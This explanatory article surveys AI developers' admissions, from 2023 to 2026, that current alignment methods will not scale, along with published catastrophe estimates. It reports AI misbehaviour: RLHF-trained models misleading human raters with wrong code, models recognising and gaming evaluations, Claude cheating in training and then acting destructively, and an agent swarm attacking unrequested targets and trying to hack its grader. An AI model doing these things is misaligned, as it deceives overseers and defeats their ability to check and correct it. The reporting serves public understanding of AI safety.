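# AI developers' public admissions that current alignment methods will not scale

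## What it means to say that alignment methods will not scale

Since 2023, several frontier developers, the companies that train the world's most capable AI models, have said publicly that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made the best-known of these statements in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a research team for the problem: "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". Superintelligence here means AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The companies have continued to build stronger models. Some observers credit them with honesty, some accuse them of recklessness, and others suspect a sales pitch. The meaning of the admissions depends on how the companies train their models.

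### Training on human judgement

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend and to act on acceptable values, including in situations unlike its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, separates these two aims in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Goal alignment is whether the system tries to do the task it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar or hostile. A coding assistant that fixes the bug it was asked to fix has goal alignment. If it also leaves a stranger's files alone when deleting them would speed up the job, it has some value alignment.

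Nobody has managed to write such values down as rules for a computer. What developers have is a language model that has learned to predict text, mostly from the web. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, recalls in *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that early models of this kind had plenty of raw ability but usually answered with something like a random page of the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turned them into assistants. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into three steps:

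1. The model produces answers, typically two to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Developers collect a large number of these comparisons.
2. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters. It gives every answer a score. In the common version, the gap between two scores yields a predicted probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other: equal scores mean even odds, and a wide gap means near certainty. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices.
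3. The developers then train the original model, by trial and error, to produce answers that score well. What it learns to maximise is the average score, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

The procedure is attractive because judging is easier than doing. Many people who could not write a good summary of a legal contract can pick the better of two. But the procedure uses only the raters' choices and a machine's imitation of them, not any direct measure of whether an answer is good. If the raters systematically prefer the wrong thing, the third step trains the model to produce it.

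Pachocki writes that an AI now usually grades the model's actions against a written specification or "constitution". This saves a great deal of human labour, but people still have to write the standard and check that the AI grader applies it properly, so the method continues to depend on human judgement.

### When the rater cannot tell

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a small model write short programs to solve programming problems and recruited ten students with programming experience to judge whether each program was correct. The students had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own tests. In a pilot, people had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers approximated a hurried rater's approval by rewarding the model in training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.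 The full set for each problem averaged 34 tests.

After the model's training, the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were actually correct barely changed. The students approved 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain the errors. The code had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and wrong programs could now pass every test that a student thought to write. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the difference between what a rater approves and what is correct, which can explain the result without assuming that the model intended to deceive anyone.

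This experiment used a small model, a simulated reward and a tight time limit, and better-paid raters with more time would probably have done better. Casper and colleagues accept that developers can fix carelessness and haste within RLHF, but they class two other problems as fundamental: people judge difficult work badly even with full information and ample time, and people can be misled. They cite an experiment in which raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Susceptibility to flattery is a milder case of the same weakness. If raters like hearing that they are right, the reward model can learn that preference, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which such a bias in the preference data carries through to a model's behaviour.

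Aschenbrenner gives an extreme version of the programming example, in which a model far beyond human ability writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, and the rater must judge whether the code hides a security backdoor. The rater can't tell, so any thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a guess, and training on guesses does not teach a model to avoid backdoors.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who cannot certify a 50-page proof may still be able to check a single step once somebody claims it is wrong. Much of the research on scalable oversight, meaning methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they cannot check unaided, uses this difference. One AI looks for errors in another's work, and a person rules only on the errors it reports. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but the absence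 of one shows only that no critic found any. The approach also requires mistakes to leave short, checkable evidence, which mistakes of judgement often don't, unlike many mistakes in proofs and programs. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production.

Software can also check every logical step of a proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no surviving confirmed substantive error in the main results of a set of AI-written proofs, and machine-checkable versions support those results. However, people had not independently reconstructed every informal proof, and the software verifies only the statement as someone encoded it. Even with these limits, the proofs can be checked more thoroughly than most AI work, since no equivalent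 program can examine a business plan or a year of automated research and certify that the system behind it acted honestly.

In 2023, OpenAI described this difficulty in general terms. Its techniques relied on people's ability to supervise AI, and people would not be able to supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so the techniques would not carry over to such systems. Jan Leike, who co-led the new team, made the same argument in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. He said RLHF will break down for these systems because it depends on people understanding in detail what the AI is doing. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI added that two other assumptions might fail. Good behaviour learned in training might not continue in real use, and models might learn to detect and undermine their supervision.

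### Four claims that are often run together

Public argument about these admissions tends to treat several different statements as one. At least four need separating:

1. Current alignment methods will fail for superintelligence.
2. No known method makes today's powerful models reliably well-behaved.
3. Developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned.
4. Catastrophe from AI has some stated probability.

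OpenAI's sentence about superintelligence is a forecast about systems that did not exist when the company published it. It does not imply that ChatGPT was out of control, and people who make the forecast often also say that today's models are useful and mostly well-behaved. Leike, by then at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that newer models were much better aligned than those of early 2025. He added that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what the models produced, and that the superintelligent case remained unsolved. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" in an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). The forecast also does not imply that the problem is hopeless. OpenAI's announcement called it tractable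 and set a target of solving it in four years.

Reliability is a present concern, and it depends more on the worst case than on the average one. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) stated that nobody had yet found a way to make "very powerful" AI "robustly helpful, honest, and harmless". The important word is "robustly", though "very powerful" describes future systems at least as naturally as the chatbots of 2023. Pachocki made the same distinction in 2026, describing the standard training as very effective in the average case but brittle. In an incident that year involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the agents respected a limit on manipulating people but went out of bounds in other ways. Average behaviour can improve while this problem gets worse, because a failure rate that is tolerable in a chatbot may be intolerable in a system with access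 to a company's servers. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) makes roughly this assessment, that more capable models have also been better aligned, but the gain has not kept up with the higher stakes.

Verification requires evidence that a model is aligned, and a developer could lack that evidence even if the model were perfectly aligned. The more worrying possibility is that a misaligned model passes its tests. An OpenAI researcher writes in a *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, so they will seem aligned in tests whether or not they are. How much this has already distorted results is disputed. In January, Leike estimated that models' awareness of being tested had some effect on Anthropic's results, but a minor one compared with the real improvement. If the OpenAI researcher is right about the trend, such reassurance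 will become less reliable with each new model, since "mostly well-behaved" is itself a conclusion from tests and observed use. Tests can also miss failures for other reasons. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations had missed.

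A probability of catastrophe depends not only on the state of alignment research but also on whether anyone builds the dangerous system, whether better methods arrive first, and how much damage a failure would do before people contained it. Someone who accepts everything above about superintelligence could still give a low figure because they trust researchers to solve the problem in time, and someone who thinks alignment is easy could give a high one because they fear what people will do with obedient machines. The figures also cover different risks. Hubinger's are for particular routes to misalignment. In early 2024, Hubinger gave a 20–25% chance that training on long-running tasks in the world would prove catastrophic, and 5–10% for misalignment arising from the initial text-prediction training alone. By late 2025, the second figure had come down to 1–5%. None of these is an estimate of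 the overall chance that AI destroys humanity, though they could easily be misquoted that way.

### Concealment and recklessness

Critics can accuse an industry that knows its product is dangerous of concealment or of recklessness. Concealment means that a company knew of a danger and hid or denied it. Recklessness means that a company knew of a serious danger and went ahead without adequate justification. Courts have their own, more exact definitions.

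Anyone can read the AI companies' warning about alignment methods on their websites, whereas the familiar corporate scandals are mostly about concealment. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the big cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades about the harms of smoking. Its remedies, which Tobacco Control Laws summarises in *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, included an order to keep the companies' internal litigation documents public for another 15 years. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes's *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) examines the oil company's own climate forecasts, and Harvard Magazine's *Documenting Climate Change Deception* (2023) contrasts them with its public communications strategy of promoting doubt over the same years. In both cases, the damning evidence was the difference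 between the companies' private files and their public statements, and it took lawsuits, journalists and historians to expose it.

Such an admission makes it hard to accuse a company of hiding the danger it admitted, though the company may still have hidden other things, such as how badly a particular model did in testing. It also makes a charge of recklessness easier to support, because a critic no longer has to prove that the company knew of the danger, only that it lacked a good enough reason to continue. How much this helps the critic depends on which of the four claims the company made. For example, a developer that has said only that its methods will fail for superintelligence has conceded a good deal about the model it says it is trying to build, but little about the one it is selling now.

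## What the companies have said, from 2023 to 2026

### 2023: a problem for models nobody had built yet

Most of the record comes from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic spoke first, publishing *Core Views on AI Safety* on 8 March 2023. Alongside the sentence about "very powerful" AI, Anthropic made the same admission more bluntly: "We do not know how to train systems to robustly behave well." It said this could lead to catastrophe if a system strategically pursued dangerous goals or made an innocent mistake in a high-stakes situation. The company compared the people supervising such systems to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

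Anthropic acknowledged that its whole view of rapid AI progress might be "completely wrongheaded" and that working on AI might have biased it. It did not consider the systems of March 2023 an imminent concern, and in a footnote it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at above 10%. So the admission was mostly about the reliability of future systems.

Anthropic also conceded, less prominently, that it might not be able to tell whether it had succeeded. If its other research went well, it expected to produce models that appeared aligned even under very hard tests. This could mean that alignment had turned out to be easy, or that a badly misaligned model was pretending to be aligned. Anthropic thought it would be nearly impossible to tell these apart without interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to determine what it is computing, and "merely very difficult"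 with it.

Since it did not know how hard the problem was, the company planned for three cases.

| Scenario | How hard alignment turns out to be | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient. The main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in power between states. | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms and perhaps help policymakers with the wider effects |
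| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. | Identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Pessimistic | People cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves, so "we must not develop or deploy" very advanced AI. | Collect evidence that safety methods cannot prevent disaster, and "sound the alarm" so that institutions can stop dangerous AI |

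For a "near-pessimistic" scenario, Anthropic suggested putting collective effort into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". It warned that signs of the bad scenarios might be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst scenario might look like the best one until very powerful systems existed. Its rule was therefore to always act as though it might be in a bad scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

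That rule is demanding if taken literally, but Anthropic didn't specify what evidence would be sufficient or who would judge it. The "we" who must not build very advanced AI could mean the company or humanity, and Anthropic described its own job in that scenario as persuading others.

The firmer promises were about procedure. Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if safety standards could be met, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. It said it was building such models because many of the most serious problems might appear only in near-human-level systems, and because some safety methods work only on large models. It accepted that this research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. As an example of its restraint, it said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022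 and kept it for safety research until publicly available models had come closer to it in capability.

At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for people to sign. The statement, reproduced in *The Problem* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. According to its *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but Yann LeCun, then the head of Meta's AI research, did not.

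The sentence contains almost no admission about alignment. It doesn't mention alignment methods or give a probability, and its signatories promised nothing. Someone worried only about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen could have signed it honestly. It matters because the heads of three competing companies signed a statement containing the word "extinction", which made it difficult for any of them to treat the subject as science fiction afterwards.

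OpenAI's superalignment announcement followed on 5 July. Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote it, partly to recruit machine learning researchers. It included the best-known admission in the field: "Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". It also said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it had chosen "superintelligence" over "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as able as people) to stress a much higher level of capability, so it was not saying that its methods would fail at human level.

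OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work and align stronger systems step by step. This required a way to train the automated researcher on tasks that people struggle to judge, and automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. OpenAI also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its techniques caught them. If the first automated researcher were subtly misaligned and nobody noticed, everything built on its work would be suspect.

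OpenAI made two promises with the plan. It set a goal of solving "the core technical challenges" within four years, by July 2027, and it pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over those four years. Because the 20% was based only on what OpenAI had already secured, the pledge would come to 2% of the new total if the company's computing power grew tenfold over the period. The pledge could still have been very large by the standards of the field. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) collects tweets in which Leike called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had invested in the subject until then.

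OpenAI also said that solving the problem would include giving evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community, so it could not simply declare success itself. It was much vaguer about failure. If it lacked very high confidence in its solutions, it hoped its findings would let the company and the community "plan appropriately". It did not promise to delay superintelligence until the problem was solved. *AISN #14*, a newsletter from that month, raised a different difficulty with the four-year goal, saying that alignment may never be conclusively solved and may need continual attention.

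On 6 December 2023, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's cofounder and chief science officer, submitted evidence to a US Senate forum titled in part "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), he told senators that people might be unable to give models good enough feedback. Anthropic thought the only way to supervise such systems would be to have AI partly supervise itself or help people do it. Kaplan described RLHF and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles, as promising, but saw "room for much more" work to make them reliable with human-level systems, a nearer threshold than OpenAI's superintelligence.

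Kaplan's tone was gentler than that of *Core Views*, though. He repeated that it "may be tricky" to build safe and steerable systems as they approach their designers' intelligence, but left out the flat statement that no one knows how. Despite the forum's title, he also left out the pessimistic scenario, which concluded that nobody should build very advanced AI. He did, however, offer a more concrete promise than anything in *Core Views*, and it was the closest that any of the 2023 statements came to a promise to stop. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, with safety requirements that rise with a model's potential for catastrophe. Scaling means making models more capable, chiefly by training larger ones with more computing power. Kaplan said the policy "implicitly" required the company to temporarily pause training of more powerful models if it scaled faster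 than it could meet the safety requirements.

### 2025: conditions for deployment

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called AI progress "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop". He wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," and listed what people could change: the order in which they built things, the applications they chose, and the way they introduced them to society. He did not include the speed of progress.

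Google DeepMind published its fullest statement, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in the same month. It is a long paper by the company's researchers, written mainly for other specialists, about harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. The researchers proposed two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, with AI helping people to judge work they could not judge alone. The second is to monitor the model and restrict what it can reach, so that it does limited harm even if it is misaligned. The paper has no sentence as quotable as OpenAI's, but the researchers would not need the second line of defence if they trusted the first. They were planning for the possibility that training fails and nobody can tell. They set out a research programme but made no promise about what Google would do if the research fell short.

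In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, OpenAI said it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. It admitted that it did "not know how to think about" systems able to do tasks that would take a person centuries. It also called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and proposed that nobody in the industry should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", which it said "requires more technical work".

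OpenAI repeated its 2023 admission that existing methods are not good enough for superintelligence. It also went beyond the research goal in its superalignment announcement by adding a norm that no company should deploy a superintelligent system until the research succeeds. The norm's scope depends on what "deploy" means, however. Training a superintelligent system is not obviously deploying it, and a company could argue that letting its own staff use one isn't either. The failures that led OpenAI to pause access to its long-task model in 2026 occurred during that kind of limited internal use.

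### 2026: a limit on speed

Amodei's long essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, focuses much more on present models than *Core Views* did. He saw "ample evidence" that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, and described training them as "more an art than a science". In one of his examples, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in some training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though, on Amodei's reading, it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by inviting Claude to cheat instead, saying this would help them understand the environments. It's hard to imagine anyone deriving that fix from a theory of how models learn.

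Amodei also acknowledged that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised during some alignment evaluations that it was being tested. When researchers altered another model's internal state so that it would treat a test as real, it became more misaligned. Amodei concluded that such awareness makes all testing before release much more uncertain. This is an admission, by the head of a company that releases models partly on the basis of such tests, that developers cannot fully verify alignment.

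Even so, Amodei spent much of the essay arguing against pessimists. He rejected the idea that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", and thought humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully. His goal for the year was to train Claude so that it "almost never" went against the spirit of its written constitution. He mainly wanted governments to pass transparency laws, because he thought much stronger measures would need better evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January. By the middle of the year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was comparing the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello.

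In September 2026 the companies' statements shifted from future systems to the current pace of work. Early that month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) took this as a sign that even the industry's leaders now agreed on the need to slow down. Pachocki's warning carries weight even for people who don't believe in superintelligence. OpenAI had said in 2023 that its methods would eventually fail, and Pachocki was now saying that the whole industry was close enough to that point to need to slow down.

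Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he said that two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. In his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them, with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group. The damage was small, but he worried that a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, might within 6 to 12 months be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

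He concluded that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He said this did not mean halting training. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could examine its training processes as well as its finished models. The other two steps in his plan, coordination among companies in democracies and then between governments worldwide, required others to act.

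Amodei also explained why he was asking for this in 2026 and not in 2023, when an open letter had called for a pause. He said that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the problem, and that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is consistent with *Core Views*, where Anthropic had expected many of the most serious problems to appear only near human level. Anthropic had also said there that it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. But if only dangerous models are worth slowing down to study, the time to slow down always comes after somebody has built them. In the same essay, Amodei called building the technology too fast "reckless", a word that critics also use about Anthropic.

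Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said less about methods. In early September, previewing the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes the remark alongside OpenAI's description of the same model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned". A model can be better aligned than its rivals and still not be well enough understood. On 14 September, Altman named two ways AI progress could go very badly: people could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. He called the loss of control "unacceptable" and wrote that safety and alignment techniques need to "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He also welcomed a federal safety framework (Revell, 2026, *Sam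 Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*).

Altman did not say whether OpenAI met the condition he had stated. About a week earlier, the company's chief scientist had come much closer to answering that question.

The most recent statement is Amodei's follow-up essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He objected to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. He thought the right choices could make it very small. He wanted legislation built on five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might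 build the technology first, the benefits are great, and he believed that safe AI is possible. He added, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

That parenthesis differs from Anthropic's 2023 rule. The company had undertaken to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not, so a lack of evidence was a reason for caution. By November 2026, the condition for stopping was that the company came to believe safe AI is impossible, so a lack of evidence does not require it to stop. The two positions are compatible, since a company can be cautious without stopping. But "we would stop" is the clearest promise of its kind that Anthropic's chief executive has made, and it depends on the company's own opinion. MIRI's memo credits OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with having voiced support for a coordinated halt to the AI race,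 which looks generous to Anthropic in light of the November essay.

The essay came with smaller promises. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed a training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the delay at six weeks or more for the first stage of training its next model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Amodei called this a "first small step" and an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, agreed that the step was small. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he estimated that this offer would slow it to about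 85.

### Who was speaking for the company

Only some of these statements commit a company to anything. *Core Views* and the superalignment announcement appeared on the companies' own websites as company policy. Amodei publishes his essays on a personal site, but he uses them to commit Anthropic to specific measures, so those passages are in effect company promises. Altman gave opinions and conditions in his September posts but did not commit OpenAI to anything.

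Staff researchers have often been franker, though they disagree with one another. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that auditing models for alignment was "starting to get really hard", according to Axios. Leike, now leading alignment science at Anthropic, is more hopeful because companies have built stronger models in many small steps, so researchers do not have to get everything right on the first try. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him saying that they can develop safeguards "incrementally with our models". These views are good evidence of what people inside the companies knew and when, but poor evidence of what the companies undertook to do, so critics should not present an employee's worst fear as the employer's position.

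### Developers that have said less

Apart from the April 2025 paper and the 2023 extinction statement, Google DeepMind has been more reserved than Anthropic or OpenAI, and it has not attached comparable promises to its warnings. Microsoft's main contribution came from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, on the same day as OpenAI's November 2025 statement. Suleyman asked how anyone could know that systems beyond human intelligence would do more good than harm, and how sure people were that they would not lose control. He was asking the right questions, but he conceded less than OpenAI did in saying "we don't have a solution".

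According to MIRI, Elon Musk's company xAI had instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and post antisemitic remarks. Musk said he had tried and failed to correct its behaviour by rewriting its standing instructions, and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model. He also said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". He was admitting that a frontier developer could not get the model it was then selling to behave as intended, though he made no general point about alignment. This was a more direct admission about a current product than anything OpenAI said in 2023. By September 2026, Scribner was listing Musk with Altman and Amodei among the chief executives calling for a slowdown.

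Meta has been the clearest dissenter. LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, argued throughout this period that fears of human extinction were greatly exaggerated and that current kinds of language models would not reach human-level intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, took a more conventional position in July 2025, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He did not say that Meta lacked a way to control such a system.

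Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek has come closest to a public warning. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, its senior researcher Chen Deli said AI is a great help to people in the short term but could eventually become a "massive challenge to humanity". In the remarks that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported, he did not discuss whether alignment methods would keep working.

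A company that has said little is not necessarily in a better technical position. Amodei observed in January that AI developers use broadly similar training and alignment techniques, which may therefore fail together. If OpenAI was right that methods relying on human supervision will not work for superintelligence, the problem applies to every developer that uses them. OpenAI's announcement was public, so its competitors cannot easily claim that they were not warned.

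## The chances of catastrophe that company leaders have given

Some people at these companies have also estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, a figure informally called p(doom). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

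### What each of them said

The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei gave a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of ...", as quoted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Neither phrase specifies extinction, since a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation could leave most people alive and "really, really badly" could describe many outcomes.

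In September 2026, replying to a colleague who had just resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that he thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post. Hubinger's earlier figures were for particular routes to misalignment, but this one is an unconditional estimate of the chance of human extinction within a set period.

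Others have given figures at least as high. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI.

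| Person | Date | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Conditional on superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None | No |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | No |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | No |
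| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not stated | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | About 10% or 20% | AI ends humanity | None | No |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies | Not stated | Unclear: he names smarter-than-human AI as the cause |
| Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI | 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Ten years after powerful AI | In effect, yes |
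| Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI | 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Ten years after powerful AI | In effect, yes |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | Declined | He said only that the risk is not zero | None | No |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015 | No number | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | None | He was describing superhuman AI |

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, declined to give a number because he thought it would imply a precision that nobody has. Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, gave two precise figures in 2023 but none in September 2026, when he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Lists of these estimates often attribute a range of 10–90% to Jan Leike, which is so wide that it is close to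 giving no estimate.

### Figures that changed in the retelling

Secondary sources have distorted Amodei's estimates the most. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, described his 10–25% as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* presented the later figure as the chance of a "society-ending disaster". The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026), attached the condition "if not properly regulated" to the 10–25%, which neither of Amodei's quoted statements contains. The condition changes the meaning a good deal because it suggests that regulation would remove the danger.

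*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives 2030 as the year for Hubinger's prediction, but ten years from September 2026 is 2036. The mistake probably comes from the post Hubinger was answering, which used the phrase "the end of the decade". Shendruk also lists Altman at ">0%", which would fit anyone who thinks disaster is possible.

Some errors come from lists that copy other lists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes Christiano's 46% among estimates of extinction risk, although his figure for most humans dying was less than half that. It also widens Musk's range to 10–30%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives a 50% estimate, based on Wikipedia, for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak about AI risk. Hinton told CNN 10–20% in August 2026, and added that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild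 guess".

### Why nobody should average or rank them

Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go really badly, and Hubinger's 10% is the chance of extinction within ten years. Such an extinction is only one way things could go really badly, so it has to be the less likely of the two, and one person could consistently hold both views. The table therefore doesn't show which of them is more pessimistic, and averaging the figures would not give the probability of either outcome.

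Conditions cause more trouble, because people often leave them out. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives this decade. To get an overall figure, the researcher also needs the chance that it arrives, say 40%, and the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't, say 1%. The calculation is:

(40% × 10%) + (60% × 1%) = 4% + 0.6% = 4.6%

So "10%" and "4.6%" can describe the same opinion. If AI progress then speeds up and the researcher raises their estimate of the chance of superintelligence this decade to 80%, the overall figure nearly doubles to 8.2%, although the researcher has not changed their mind about how hard alignment is.

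The calculation also works in reverse for Hubinger's 10%, which has no condition attached. If he thought superintelligence had an even chance of arriving within the decade and was the only source of danger, his estimate of the chance of extinction given superintelligence would have to be above 20%. He would then be at least twice as pessimistic about superintelligence as the imaginary researcher, even though both gave a figure of 10%.

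Real forecasters' answers change in the same way. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years.

| Deadline | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
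| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

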